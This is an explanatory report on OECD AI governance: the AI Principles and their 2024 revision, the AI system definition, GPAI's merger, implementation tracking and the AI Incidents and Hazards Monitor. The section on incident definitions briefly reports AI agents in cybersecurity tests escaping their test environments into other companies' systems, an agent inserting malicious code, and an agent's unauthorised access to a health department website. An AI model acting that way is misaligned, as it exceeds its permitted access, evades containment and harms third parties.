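# The OECD and the governance of artificial intelligence

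## What is the OECD, and why does it work on AI?

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is an intergovernmental organisation of 38 countries, based in Paris, that began work in 1961. Most of its members are rich democracies, and most of its output is economic, including statistics, country reviews, forecasts, and agreed standards on matters from corporate tax to bribery. In May 2019 its members adopted the Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence, the first intergovernmental standard on AI. Its five principles and five policy recommendations are known as the OECD AI Principles. The OECD has since built a public database of AI policies, a network of experts and a measurement programme around them. Since July 2024 it has also housed the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which now has 46 member countries plus the European Union. This work gives the OECD no power over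 AI companies or over governments that ignore its advice.

The OECD, an economic organisation, came to work on AI through its interest in the technology's adoption. In the preamble to the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), its member governments treat trust as a condition for the spread of digital technology and hope to make trustworthiness "a competitive parameter in the global marketplace". The reasoning is roughly that people and firms hesitate to use systems they do not trust, so safeguards and a stable policy environment serve growth as well as rights.

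### Rules without enforcement

The OECD's governing body is its Council, chaired by the Secretary-General, currently Mathias Cormann. Each member country has one seat, and the European Union also takes part. The OECD says the Council decides by consensus. Below the Council, the OECD reports more than 300 committees and other bodies, where national officials working in the same field meet, and a Secretariat of more than 3,500 people, who do the drafting, statistics and analysis.

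The Council can adopt Decisions, which bind every member except those that abstain at the time, and Recommendations, which bind nobody. A Recommendation is a political commitment, unlike a treaty, which binds the states that ratify it. Governments that accept a Recommendation (its adherents) undertake to do their best to carry it out. In practice, Decisions and Recommendations differ less than their legal status suggests. Instituto Talanoa's *Enhancing Brazil´s environmental regulatory effectiveness* (2023), a Brazilian policy paper, points out that the OECD has no sanctions for a breach of either, so both depend on peer pressure and published comparisons of performance. A tax-law article, *The Legal Effects of the OECD Commentary as a Non Binding Recommendation* (2003), made a similar point, saying that the OECD's role has been "more in terms of informing, coordinating and promoting than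 legislating".

In exchange, governments get speed. The OECD's Recommendation took twelve months from the decision to start work to adoption. The Council of Europe, a separate human-rights organisation in Strasbourg, opened a binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Two years later, its rapporteur was still urging governments to ratify the treaty so that it could enter into force (Karamanli, 2026, *The role of the OECD in evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence*).

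Instruments of this kind are soft law, meaning agreed rules without legal force. They work through reputation, imitation and later adoption into binding law. The OECD starts by defining terms. The Recommendation defines an AI system, in essence, as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions that can affect its surroundings. If two countries base their rules on the same definition, a company can tell whether its product falls under both sets of rules, and officials can compare them.

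The next step is to compare countries. The Recommendation calls for governments to develop indicators that work across borders, and the Secretariat collects national strategies and laws in one place. These comparisons create peer pressure, because an official whose country has done little has to explain that to colleagues at the next committee meeting. Formal reporting is slow. The responsible committee must report to the Council on implementation within five years of the latest revision, and at least once every ten years after that.

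The last step is adoption into national law, which is up to each government. A ministry that needs a legal definition of AI can avoid an argument by borrowing one that dozens of governments have already accepted. The OECD has more influence over countries that want to join. Under the accession process set out in its *Members and partners*, committees examine whether a candidate is willing and able to implement the relevant legal instruments, and often ask for changes. This is the closest thing the OECD has to enforcement, and it ends when the candidate becomes a member. Argentina, Brazil, Bulgaria, Croatia, Indonesia, Peru, Romania and Thailand were all going through accession in June 2026, according to the OECD's *Statement of the Chair of the 2026 MCM* (2026).

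### From a forum in 2016 to an adopted text

The OECD's AI work began with a Technology Foresight Forum on AI in 2016 and a conference, *AI: Intelligent Machines, Smart Policies*, in 2017. In May 2018 the Committee on Digital Economy Policy (CDEP), the body of national officials responsible for digital matters, agreed to set up a group of experts to work out what a set of principles might contain. The group called itself AIGO, but today a different, more official body uses that acronym.

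More than 50 people took part. The OECD's list of participants names Wonki Min, a South Korean vice-minister who also chaired CDEP, as chair. About half of the others were delegates from OECD member countries, including several academics. Russia sent two people, and Singapore and the United Arab Emirates sent one each. The business delegation included IBM and Microsoft. Trade unions, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the engineering association IEEE were also represented. The invited experts included Verity Harding of DeepMind, OpenAI's then policy director Jack Clark, researchers from MIT and Harvard, and an assistant director-general of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. Nobody on the list represented China, India or any African government.

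The group met four times between September 2018 and February 2019, with one subgroup working on what counts as AI and another on the lifecycle of an AI system. Officials in CDEP then turned its proposal into a draft Recommendation, consulted other OECD bodies, and approved the text at a special meeting on 14 and 15 March 2019. The Council, meeting at ministerial level, adopted it on 22 May. Companies and campaigners therefore helped shape the substance at the start, but governments alone took the final decision. In June, G20 leaders welcomed a set of principles drawn from the Recommendation.

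### Who does the work today

CDEP became the Digital Policy Committee in 2024. Its AI work is handled by the Working Party on AI Governance, the current AIGO, which the committee created in early 2022 by giving official status to an informal expert group on national AI policies. The OECD describes the delegates as mainly the officials in charge of AI policy in their own countries. They direct the work programme and help governments apply the Principles. Proposals can move quickly from the working party to the Council. The committee and AIGO met jointly on 16 October 2023 to approve a new definition of an AI system, and the Council adopted it on 8 November.

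The Secretariat's Division for AI and Emerging Digital Technologies does the staff work. Its head, Sara Rendtorff-Smith, took over in January 2026 after handling technology diplomacy at Denmark's mission to the United Nations (OECD, *Sara Rendtorff-Smith*). The deputy head, Karine Perset, oversees GPAI and the public website OECD.AI (OECD, *Karine Perset*).

A network of outside experts, which the committee agreed to create in 2019, supplies the division with knowledge and a degree of legitimacy. Under their terms of reference (OECD, 2024), the experts are unpaid volunteers who work in groups. Each group meets by video for about 90 minutes every six to eight weeks, and a member government may nominate up to two people per group. The groups aim for full consensus but can settle for "rough consensus", meaning at least half the participants plus one. They cannot issue guidance in the OECD's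 name. The Secretariat in Paris proposes their co-chairs, coordinates their work and writes the reports. It may draw on a group's discussions even when the members fail to agree, provided that the report describes the disagreement neutrally.

Most outsiders encounter this work through OECD.AI, a website that opened in February 2020. The OECD says the site's policy database covers almost 70 countries. The site also has live data on AI research and investment, a catalogue of tools for building trustworthy systems, a monitor of AI incidents and a blog. An OECD.AI Index is due there in interactive form towards the end of 2026. It is meant to assess how far countries have implemented the Recommendation, and would be the most direct comparison of countries in the OECD's AI work so far.

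### The Global Partnership on AI

GPAI started as a separate venture from the OECD. France and Canada announced it in 2019 and launched it in June 2020 to bridge "the gap between theory and practice on AI policy" (OECD, 2024). Because GPAI had its own membership, its fifteen founding members could include India and Singapore, which do not belong to the OECD. It also had its own ministerial council, its own experts, and nationally funded research centres in Montreal and Paris, and later Tokyo, to run practical projects. The OECD only hosted the secretariat, under an agreement with the two founding governments.

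That agreement was due to end in December 2023, and talks on a replacement failed. Members extended it by six months and set up a working group, which proposed two options: a secretariat outside the OECD, or a merger with the OECD's own AI programme. GPAI's executive council chose the merger on 7 March 2024. GPAI's concept note for the merger (GPAI, 2024) criticised the existing arrangement for having "two separate but overlapping Secretariats" and promised lower costs and less duplication. Each member had contributed EUR 54,000 to the old secretariat. The proposed fee of EUR 20,000 applied only to members outside the OECD, since OECD countries already pay through the core budget. The note also said that members wanted operations that "serve the Members" and more varied products, which reads like an indirect complaint about earlier output. GPAI's executive council approved the plan on 26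 June 2024 and gave ministers two days to object.

Ministers announced the merger in New Delhi on 3 and 4 July. The new GPAI took in all 38 OECD countries and six others (Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore), 44 in total, plus the European Union. Under the declaration adopted there by GPAI (2024), all of them take part on an equal footing and admit new members by consensus. The structure has several layers:

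- The Council brings ministers together, normally once a year, to set the general direction.
- The Plenary meets at least twice a year and does the real deciding, on reports, the work programme and membership. Business, unions and civil society may speak there but have no part in decisions.
- The Steering Group prepares business between Plenary meetings and decides nothing.
- The expert community, a merger of GPAI's experts with the OECD's network, now has more than 500 members.

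Equality among GPAI members has limits that the declaration does not mention. GPAI follows the OECD's rules of procedure, and its budget is part of the OECD's. Only the OECD Council can amend the Recommendation on which the partnership is based, including its Principles. India can block a GPAI report, but it has no seat on the Council.

Malta and Saudi Arabia joined the partnership at its New Delhi meeting in February 2026. The OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* lists the conditions for entry: adherence to the Recommendation, an active role in advancing responsible AI "grounded in human rights", and the capacity to nominate competent experts. Saudi Arabia is an absolute monarchy, so existing members evidently do not take the second condition to require democracy. The priorities ministers named at the meeting included new data on computing capacity, wider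 use of the reporting framework for developers of advanced AI, and a policy toolkit for countries outside the partnership (GPAI, 2026). They also asked for more analysis of AI agents, systems that pursue a task over many steps with limited human direction. The OECD's *Agentic AI in organisations* (2026), published in September, is a typical product. It is a working paper based on interviews with organisations that build or use AI agents.

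### A club without China

The obvious objection is that a few dozen mostly wealthy countries, not including China, wrote a standard for a technology that affects everyone. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) calls China "the other major player in developing AI". China belongs to neither the OECD nor GPAI, but it is one of the OECD's five Key Partners, so its officials may join policy discussions and its figures appear in OECD statistics.

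Defenders of the OECD reply that non-members can take part. The Recommendation invites them to adhere, GPAI admits countries that the OECD has not, and China belongs to the G20, whose leaders welcomed principles taken from the same text. This reply is somewhat convincing for Brazil, which is in GPAI and negotiating OECD membership, and for India. It is less so for Africa, where Senegal is GPAI's only African member, and hardly at all for China, because any current GPAI member could block its admission. Countries that adhere to the Recommendation are also signing a text that others wrote, and they do not gain a vote on the next version.

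UNESCO and the United Nations reach more countries than the OECD does. UNESCO's member states, including China, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of AI in 2021, and GPAI's ministers affirmed their commitment to both it and the OECD's own Recommendation in New Delhi. The UN has set up a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which was due to hold its first session in July 2026. The Irish Times reported that China does not oppose international oversight within the UN framework. The OECD has chosen to contribute to these bodies' work rather than compete with them. It submitted proposals to the Global Dialogue in April 2026, and the panel's preliminary report, released on 1 July, refers to four OECD resources, including OECD.AI and the incident monitor. Countries outside the OECD may find it more acceptable to use its evidence through these bodies than to sign up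 to its standards.

### The United States inside the OECD

Of the OECD's advantages, US membership would be the most damaging to lose. The Trump administration is withdrawing the country from UNESCO, one of several UN bodies it has abandoned, according to the Irish news site Gript. Its dispute with the OECD has been about tax. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) mentions the OECD because of its global tax deal, which the President disowned on his first day back in office. Financial News' *US Leaving International Organizations One After Another... Pulling Out of OECD Too?* (2025) reported that Republicans in Congress had also proposed cutting off the organisation's funding. The administration and the OECD then reached a separate arrangement on tax. IGCC's *Why a populist Trump administration struck a side deal with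 the OECD* attributes this outcome to the OECD having built its scheme on an existing American one, and finds the same pattern in agreements on bribery and illicit finance.

The United States is sceptical of international AI governance, but its position is not settled. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 objects to "vague 'codes of conduct'" from international bodies. The Atlantic Council notes that the plan also names the OECD among the forums where Washington wants to counter its adversaries' influence, which gives the United States a reason to remain involved. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, called the White House "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance". He also saw possible benefits in working with other countries on "real-world harms" such as cyberattacks and deepfakes, and said that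 the administration had not yet decided on its approach, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). Later that month he presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity and told governments to stop approaching AI mainly "through the lens of restriction", according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026).

The United States remains on GPAI's list of members. But at the end of the OECD's ministerial meeting that June, Finland, as chair, issued a statement on its sole responsibility. The statement supports AI development in line with the Principles but commits no other government to anything. Because the OECD works by consensus, the United States can block a new AI standard without leaving the organisation.

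## What do the OECD AI Principles say, and do governments follow them?

The five principles address anyone who builds, deploys or runs AI, and the five recommendations that follow them address governments. In the OECD's current wording, which dates from May 2024, the principles come down to this:

- Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being. AI should benefit people and the planet, for instance by reducing inequality or protecting nature. This is mainly a statement of purpose, and a company would struggle to breach it.
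- Respect for human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which covers fairness and privacy. Organisations should build in safeguards such as human oversight. A bank that screens loan applicants with AI would check the system for discrimination and let its staff overrule it.
- Transparency and explainability. People should know when they are dealing with AI, including at work. Anyone whom a system harms should receive enough information to challenge its output.
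- Robustness, security and safety. Systems should work properly in normal use and under foreseeable misuse, and people should be able to override, repair or retire those that misbehave.
- Accountability. Organisations answer for their systems according to their role. They should keep records of datasets and decisions, so that someone can later work out what went wrong, and manage risks at every stage of a system's life.

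The recommendations to governments read more like industrial policy. Governments should consider long-term public investment in AI research, open datasets and open-source tools, and should widen access to data, computing power and connectivity. They should let firms test systems in controlled settings and adapt regulation to encourage innovation and competition. As AI changes jobs, they should offer training and social protection. They should co-operate with other countries, particularly on technical standards and comparable statistics. The recommendations do not include banning, licensing or inspecting AI systems.

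### What counts as an AI system

The definition of an AI system determines which systems the Principles cover. The OECD Council rewrote it in November 2023, a year after ChatGPT came out.

| 2019 wording | 2023 wording | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|
| "human-defined objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" | Covers goals that nobody wrote down, such as those a system picks up from training data |
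| can "make" outputs | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | Shifts attention to how the system gets from input to output; the input can come from people or machines |
| predictions, recommendations or decisions | adds "content" | Brings in generative AI |
| "real or virtual environments" | "physical or virtual environments" | Clearer, and closer to other international texts |
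| "varying levels of autonomy" | levels of "autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment" | Recognises that some systems keep changing in use |

A basic thermostat follows a rule that an engineer wrote, such as turning on the heating below 20 degrees. Read literally, the 2019 text counted the thermostat as an AI system, because it makes a decision that affects a real environment in pursuit of a human's goal. That is harder to argue under the 2023 text, because the thermostat applies a rule rather than working one out. One could still argue it, because the 2023 definition's word "infers" is loose and the definition does not explicitly exclude fixed rules.

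A regression model that estimates house prices is a clearer case. A person chooses the variables, such as floor area and location, and the computer calculates their weights from past sales. If a lender uses the estimates to approve mortgages, the model fits both versions of the definition. It stays fixed after deployment, but it still counts under the 2023 definition, which states that systems vary in adaptiveness without requiring any.

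The 2019 definition fits chatbots poorly. A poem written by a chatbot is not obviously a prediction, a recommendation or a decision, although an engineer could argue that the model predicts one word after another. A chatbot's makers also don't define an objective for every conversation. The revised definition removes the doubt by adding "content" and "implicit objectives".

### How the definition entered law

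Article 3 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, repeats the main phrases of the OECD's definition almost word for word. It differs slightly in saying that a system is "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" and "may exhibit adaptiveness" after deployment. An explanatory recital excludes systems that run on rules "defined solely by natural persons", such as a thermostat. In guidelines of February 2025, the European Commission also excluded some uses of linear and logistic regression because, in its view, they do not go beyond basic data processing. A formula that predicts house prices can therefore count as an AI system under the OECD Recommendation but not under the Act.

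The Council of Europe's AI convention copies the 2023 definition nearly intact, except that outputs "may" rather than "can" influence an environment. Both the older and newer versions are in use in the United States. Congress used the 2019 wording in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 and added a description of how a system perceives its surroundings and builds models of them. That description closely follows a text by the OECD's original drafting group. President Trump's January 2025 executive order on AI still relies on the Act's definition. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on developers of the most advanced models, includes the newer phrases about inference and implicit objectives, but uses them to define an "artificial intelligence model", whereas the OECD uses them to define a system.

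The EU AI Act gives providers of AI models and providers of AI systems different duties, so a company that adds a filter to someone else's model needs to know which of the two it has changed. The OECD is partly responsible for the confusion between them. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and traced most of the official definitions back to the OECD. They found that in 2022 the OECD described a model as a representation of a system's surroundings. By 2024 it also described a model as the core component that turns inputs into outputs, which is close to a description of a system. Sun and colleagues accept, however, that open-ended terms are appropriate in a non-binding standard, and they note that the OECD deliberately left liability out of its definition.

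The laws took mostly vocabulary from the OECD. According to the OECD's (2024) report to the Council on the Recommendation's first five years, the AI Act bans systems that pose "unacceptable" risks and requires conformity assessments before high-risk systems go on sale. Neither obligation comes from the Recommendation. The 2020 American act mostly organises federal research, and the California law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. Some of the AI Act's other duties, on record-keeping, human oversight and risk management, resemble the Principles, but the OECD was not the only possible source. The EU's own expert group had published similar ethics guidelines in April 2019, a month before the Recommendation.

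The OECD and the EU also influenced each other's definitions. According to an OECD memorandum quoted by Sun and colleagues, one purpose of the 2023 revision was to "support broad alignment" with work under way in the EU. The EU's final text then moved closer to the OECD's. Companies benefit from the shared wording whoever wrote it first, but it is weak evidence that the EU followed the OECD.

### What changed in May 2024

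The new definition came before a fuller revision. In its report, the OECD judged the Recommendation "fit for purpose overall" but saw gaps that general-purpose and generative AI had exposed. Developers can test a translation tool or a credit-scoring system for its recognisable purpose, but a general-purpose model has many uses, including some its developer never planned. Under the revised human-rights principle, organisations should therefore guard against uses outside a system's intended purpose and against intentional or unintentional misuse.

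The main safety addition is that people should be able to override, repair or safely take out of service a system that risks causing undue harm or shows "undesired behaviour". The OECD tied this to discussions about humans losing control of AI, a key topic at the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Yet *Evolving with innovation*, a post on the OECD's website, presents the Principles as a response to tangible risks "rather than hypothetical scenarios". The clause is also mild, since it applies "as appropriate" and doesn't specify who should be able to shut a system down or what should make them do so. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American advocacy group, goes further and includes a "Termination Obligation" in its recommendations for 2025, published in *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values*.

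Generative AI also made it easy to produce convincing fake text, images and video. The revised text mentions misinformation and disinformation under human rights, and under safety it calls for mechanisms to strengthen information integrity "where technically feasible". Both passages add that freedom of expression must be respected, but neither explains how to do that while countering false information.

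The revision also moved traceability and risk management from the safety principle to the accountability principle, because the OECD had concluded that they apply to all the principles. It extended them along the supply chain, so organisations should adopt responsible business conduct and co-operate with their suppliers and users. For example, a hospital that buys a diagnostic tool built on another company's model cannot inspect the training data, so it depends on what the developer is willing to share. The report suggests that hardware makers, investors and rights holders may also need to take part. The listed risks now include risks to intellectual property and labour rights. The OECD's due diligence guidance for responsible AI has since given companies practical advice on these points.

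A less noticed change in 2024 weakened the text. Under the 2019 version, people harmed by an AI decision were supposed to be able to challenge it using plain information about the factors and logic behind it. The 2024 version offers plain information to everyone affected, harmed or not, but only "where feasible and useful". People who want to challenge a decision are still owed information, but it no longer has to be plain or cover the system's logic. This may be realistic, given how hard it is to explain a large model's output.

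### How the OECD tracks implementation

Formal support for the Principles is broad. By December 2023, the 38 OECD members plus Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine had adhered to them, and so had undertaken to implement them. G20 leaders, including those of China, India, Russia and Saudi Arabia, welcomed the G20 AI Principles, which contain the same ideas, at Osaka in 2019, but welcoming them in a summit declaration did not commit governments to implement them.

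The European Union moved quickly to become the 47th adherent in May 2024. The Council of the European Union's *EU's adherence to the OECD Draft Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) shows that the Commission announced its intention on 19 April and that national delegates had examined the text by 23 April without expressing any reservations. The total has presumably risen since, because Saudi Arabia had to adhere in order to join GPAI.

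The OECD relies mostly on adherents' own reports to learn what they do. National officials report new policies to the OECD.AI database twice a year. In January 2024 it held 1,020 initiatives, of which adherents had reported about 850. These included 41 national AI strategies, whereas only a handful of countries had one in 2017. The Secretariat matches the initiatives to the Principles. For example, it counted about 400 under the recommendation on digital ecosystems, a category broad enough to include both national strategies and AI measures against COVID-19. It is hard to tell from such counts whether a policy is funded, let alone whether it works.

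The OECD's report to the Council relies heavily on this database and found evidence of progress on all ten items. That finding calls for some caution because the governments under review supplied much of the evidence and their delegates helped develop the report. But the report also found that few countries monitor or evaluate their AI strategies, that information on public research spending is imprecise and hard to compare, and that efforts to track AI's effect on jobs are limited. The OECD also sent delegates a questionnaire, but only seventeen answered the question about the main opportunities of generative AI, and only seven answered the one about its main risks.

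The newer OECD.AI Index is meant to be more systematic. The OECD (2026) combines 28 indicators into a composite measure with five components, one for each recommendation to governments. To build it, the OECD fills gaps in the data with estimates (imputation), puts quantities in different units on a common scale (normalisation), and decides how much each indicator should count (weighting). All three steps involve judgement, and different choices could change how a country compares with its neighbours.

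The OECD published the paper in February 2026, and the Index is now online, with profiles of the member countries that show their relative strengths and areas for improvement. The OECD says that the Index neither ranks countries nor measures implementation in absolute terms, and that year-to-year changes need careful reading because the indicators may change. A government with a poor profile can therefore cite these caveats, which weakens the peer pressure on which soft law depends.

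The Index is also narrower than originally planned. *AI Index*, an earlier OECD outline, proposed a framework that would draw on all ten items and inform the 2024 review. The Index came out almost two years too late for the review, and its components follow only the five recommendations to governments. Research funding and computing capacity are easier to compare across countries than fairness or accountability, but this narrower scope leaves out all five values-based principles, which are what most people mean by the OECD AI Principles.

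### Did the Principles cause any of these policies?

Some of the policies that the OECD lists are consistent with the Principles but cannot be effects of them, because they are older. The OECD's report cites France's Digital Republic Law and the EU's data protection regulation, both from 2016, as examples for transparency. The rise in national strategies is also hard to attribute to the Principles, because governments had begun writing strategies by 2017, and commercial rivalry and later ChatGPT gave governments plenty of other reasons to continue.

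The evidence of influence is better where governments say they used the Principles. Italy, Korea, Lithuania and Türkiye told the OECD that their national strategies draw on them. The United Kingdom based the non-binding principles in its 2023 white paper on them, and Israel took a similar approach. Denmark and Ireland included the Principles in guidelines for the public sector. These are real cases of influence, though mostly on documents that, like the Principles, are not binding. In Canada, officials described the proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as aligned with the Principles, but the bill died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025.

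The definition is still the most convincing evidence, because shared phrases are hard to explain by coincidence. But none of the evidence shows what governments would have done without the Recommendation. The EU would almost certainly have regulated AI anyway. Countries with fewer specialist officials may have relied on the OECD more. Comparing their drafts from before and after adherence would be a good test, but the OECD's reports don't include this comparison.

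### Criticisms and replies

Adherents complain that the Principles are vague, and some told the OECD that their main difficulty was turning such high-level statements into practical measures. Four of the five principles contain qualifiers such as "appropriate to the context" or "as appropriate", so a company that does very little can usually argue that little was appropriate. The OECD's reply is that detail belongs elsewhere. In June 2026 it launched an AI Policy Toolkit, which helps officials find examples from other countries and adapt them. According to Digital Watch's *OECD launches AI Policy Toolkit for governments*, the OECD developed the tool with future users through interviews and workshops in Southeast Asia, Latin America and Africa. The toolkit is a reasonable answer for governments that want to act, but it does nothing about those that use the Principles' vagueness as an excuse.

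A deeper criticism is that the Principles give no order of priority when they conflict. Jess Whittlestone and colleagues argued in *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics* (2019) that high-level principles are of limited use until someone works through the tensions between them. They wrote about AI principles in general, before the OECD adopted its own, but the point applies to the OECD's too. For example, to check whether a hiring system discriminates by ethnicity, an employer may need sensitive data that it would otherwise avoid collecting for privacy reasons. The Recommendation says only that the principles are complementary and "should be considered as a whole".

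The best defence of leaving the principles unranked is that countries probably could not have agreed on a fixed order, and that one might have been unwise. Constitutions also list rights without ranking them, and courts weigh them case by case. In its post on the 2024 revision, the OECD makes the related argument that countries can adapt non-binding principles to their own circumstances. But courts produce reasoned decisions that later courts can follow. The OECD has no equivalent process, so two adherents can resolve the same conflict between principles in opposite ways and both report progress.

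On sanctions, Brent Mittelstadt argued in *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019) that medical ethics works partly because doctors face legal and professional accountability, which AI developers largely lack. CAIDP therefore campaigns for the Council of Europe's treaty and for enforcement of laws such as the AI Act. Supporters of the OECD can answer that the Principles were in use years before either existed, and that both borrowed from them. Several adherents told the OECD that the Principles are valuable but may not be enough on their own, and that controlling the risks also requires measures such as regulation.

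## How does the OECD measure what AI can do and the harm it causes?

Governments that want to act on the Principles need to know what has already gone wrong with AI and what the technology can do. The OECD gets most of its evidence on harm by monitoring news reports. It has also built scales that compare AI's abilities with people's, and surveyed thousands of employers and workers about AI's effect on jobs.

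### Which events count

Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, drew on a review of more than 30 standards, laws and other frameworks. They define an AI incident as an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to at least one of these harms:

- injury or harm to people's health, including their mental health
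- disruption of critical infrastructure, which in some countries includes elections and the financial system
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment, where "property" extends to an organisation's finances and reputation

An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to one of the same harms, so near misses count as hazards. An incident or hazard is "serious" if it causes or could cause deaths or comparably grave damage. An AI disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a whole community and may exceed its capacity to cope. Perset and Aranda let each country decide what counts as serious.

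The definitions are broad. Training a model on copyrighted books can be an incident before anyone has used the model. Misuse counts as well as malfunction, so a fraudster who uses a voice-cloning tool causes an AI incident even though the tool works properly.

Events in 2026 tested the distinction between the two terms. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, describes how AI agents undergoing cybersecurity tests broke out of their test environments and into other companies' systems. These companies included Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In another case, agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project.

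A break-in that costs the victim money to investigate and repair is an incident, because financial harm to an organisation counts as harm to property. A break-in that exposes personal data in breach of privacy law is also an incident. Malicious code caught before it does damage is a near miss, and therefore a hazard. It is harder to classify an agent that enters a company's network and leaves without taking anything or causing a measurable cost. The access may well be illegal, but the definition covers only breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, and a computer-misuse law does not obviously qualify. On a strict reading, this is a hazard. However, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM) labels an OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian health department website in June 2026 an incident, mainly because the agent gained unauthorised access.

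Neither label creates a legal duty. But if a government borrowed the OECD's terms and required companies to report only incidents, it might never learn of an AI agent that escaped containment but did no damage. The same containment failure could be harmless or harmful, depending partly on what the agent finds once it is out.

### How the monitor works

AIM searches the news for incidents and hazards every day. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* sets out the process that it has used since November 2024:

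1. Event Registry, a news database, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into "events". AIM retrieves the events that carry AI-related tags, such as facial recognition or self-driving cars. There are about 1,000 of these a day.
2. A small language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, reads a summary of each event and filters out those that seem irrelevant. A larger model, GPT-4o, then sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
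3. The models repeat the exercise on the text of each article, and the most common label wins. If the summary suggested an incident but two out of three articles describe a hazard, the event becomes a hazard. If none of the articles describes either, AIM drops the event.
4. A third model, o3-mini, writes a title and summary and fills in details such as the type of harm, its severity, the country and the people affected. It works from three articles by different outlets, chosen by the outlets' ranking in their own countries.
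5. AIM turns the summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and finds the ten existing entries with the most similar lists. The o3-mini model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them. If not, AIM creates a new entry.

The published method does not mention a human check at any stage. The three models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones could probably do the job better.

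The OECD says in one place that classification produces around 10 incidents and hazards a day, and in another that AIM detects 30 a day on average, without explaining the difference. It is more likely that one figure is out of date than that grouping reduced 30 events to 10 entries, because the OECD gives the figure of 10 for the classification stage, which comes before the final grouping. AIM's front page showed about 18,935 entries in November 2026. At 30 a day, the current method would have produced more than 21,000 in two years, on top of any older entries, so AIM cannot have published an average of 30 entries a day over that period.

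Some of the labels are also questionable. On 10 November 2026 AIM's listed hazards included a forecast that AI could eliminate 800,000 jobs in Germany over 15 years and Microsoft's lobbying against a proposed American ban on Chinese data-centre components. AIM classed 850 job cuts at the airline Qantas as an incident on the grounds that they violated labour rights, although redundancies are often legal. An entry from the previous day, on cybercrime in Hyderabad, is labelled a hazard on the grounds that no harm has occurred yet, but its summary reports significant financial fraud. The OECD describes the monitor as a beta version and asks readers not to treat its contents as official views.

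### Why the count is not a rate of harm

Even with better labels, AIM's total would not measure how dangerous AI is. AIM has no denominator for calculating a rate, such as the number of people who use AI or the number of decisions AI systems make. Its entries also vary enormously in size, but each adds one to the total. One concerns an AI assistant that deleted a law professor's lecture notes, which the professor later recovered. Another, the OECD's *Dramatic Surge in Deepfake AI Harms in 2025* (2025), covers a year in which the volume of deepfakes grew by nearly 900%.

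AIM probably counts some events more than once. It collects articles on an event for four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to end up as a separate event. The entry on the Australian website breach is dated November, five months after the breach, because the prime minister had just announced a new AI regulator in response.

*AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a talk on the OECD's monitoring system, AIM, reported that the number of incidents in the news was rising but was stable as a proportion of all AI-related events. According to AIM's front page, incidents have fallen as a share of AI news. These findings help counter the impression that AI is failing more and more often, but neither the count nor the share measures the rate of harm. If newspapers doubled their coverage of AI investment while the number of harmful events stayed the same, the share would fall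 by up to half without anyone being safer.

News coverage also misses many incidents. African countries accounted for only about 1.3% of the incidents in AIM between February 2020 and July 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Strengthening AI incident monitoring and reporting in Africa for global AI safety*. Their share in the AI Incident Database itself was about 4.2%. Neither figure probably reflects Africa's share of the harm. The OECD also acknowledges that large AI companies track incidents themselves but keep most of the information confidential.

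The data are better suited to studying media attention. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) uses them this way, sorting reports into 14 themes, including child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and synthetic media. It finds that some themes take up a growing share of coverage, others come and go, and others decline. A theme can decline because the problem has eased or because journalists have lost interest, and the AIM data don't show which.

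### A common form for reporting incidents

To address gaps in news coverage, the OECD has developed a standard form for incident reports, which governments could build into their own systems. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) assembled it from four sources in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*. These include AIM; the AI Incident Database, where people review each case before adding it; and the OECD's portal on product recalls, which covers 47 jurisdictions.

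The OECD's 2022 Framework for the Classification of AI Systems helps policymakers tell systems apart by their likely effects. It has 37 criteria under five headings: people and planet, economic context, data and input, AI model, and task and output. Two systems might use the same image-recognition model, one to sort holiday photos and the other to look for tumours in scans. They would look alike under "AI model" but very different under "people and planet", which covers most of the reasons for regulating the tumour-detection system.

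The four sources yielded 88 possible criteria for describing an incident. Perset and colleagues kept the 10 that appeared in at least three of the sources, such as the country and the industry. They then added 19 less common ones that they considered essential, such as the amount of harm, for a total of 29. Three of the four sources are the OECD's own, so a criterion could be among the first 10 because the OECD had used it repeatedly.

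Only seven criteria are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's connection to the incident, information about the person reporting, supporting material, the severity and the type of harm. The date, the country and the names of the system and its developer are optional. This makes sense for members of the public, who may not know whose model rejected their job application, but much less sense for a developer reporting on its own product. Authorities that adopt the form may make more of the criteria mandatory.

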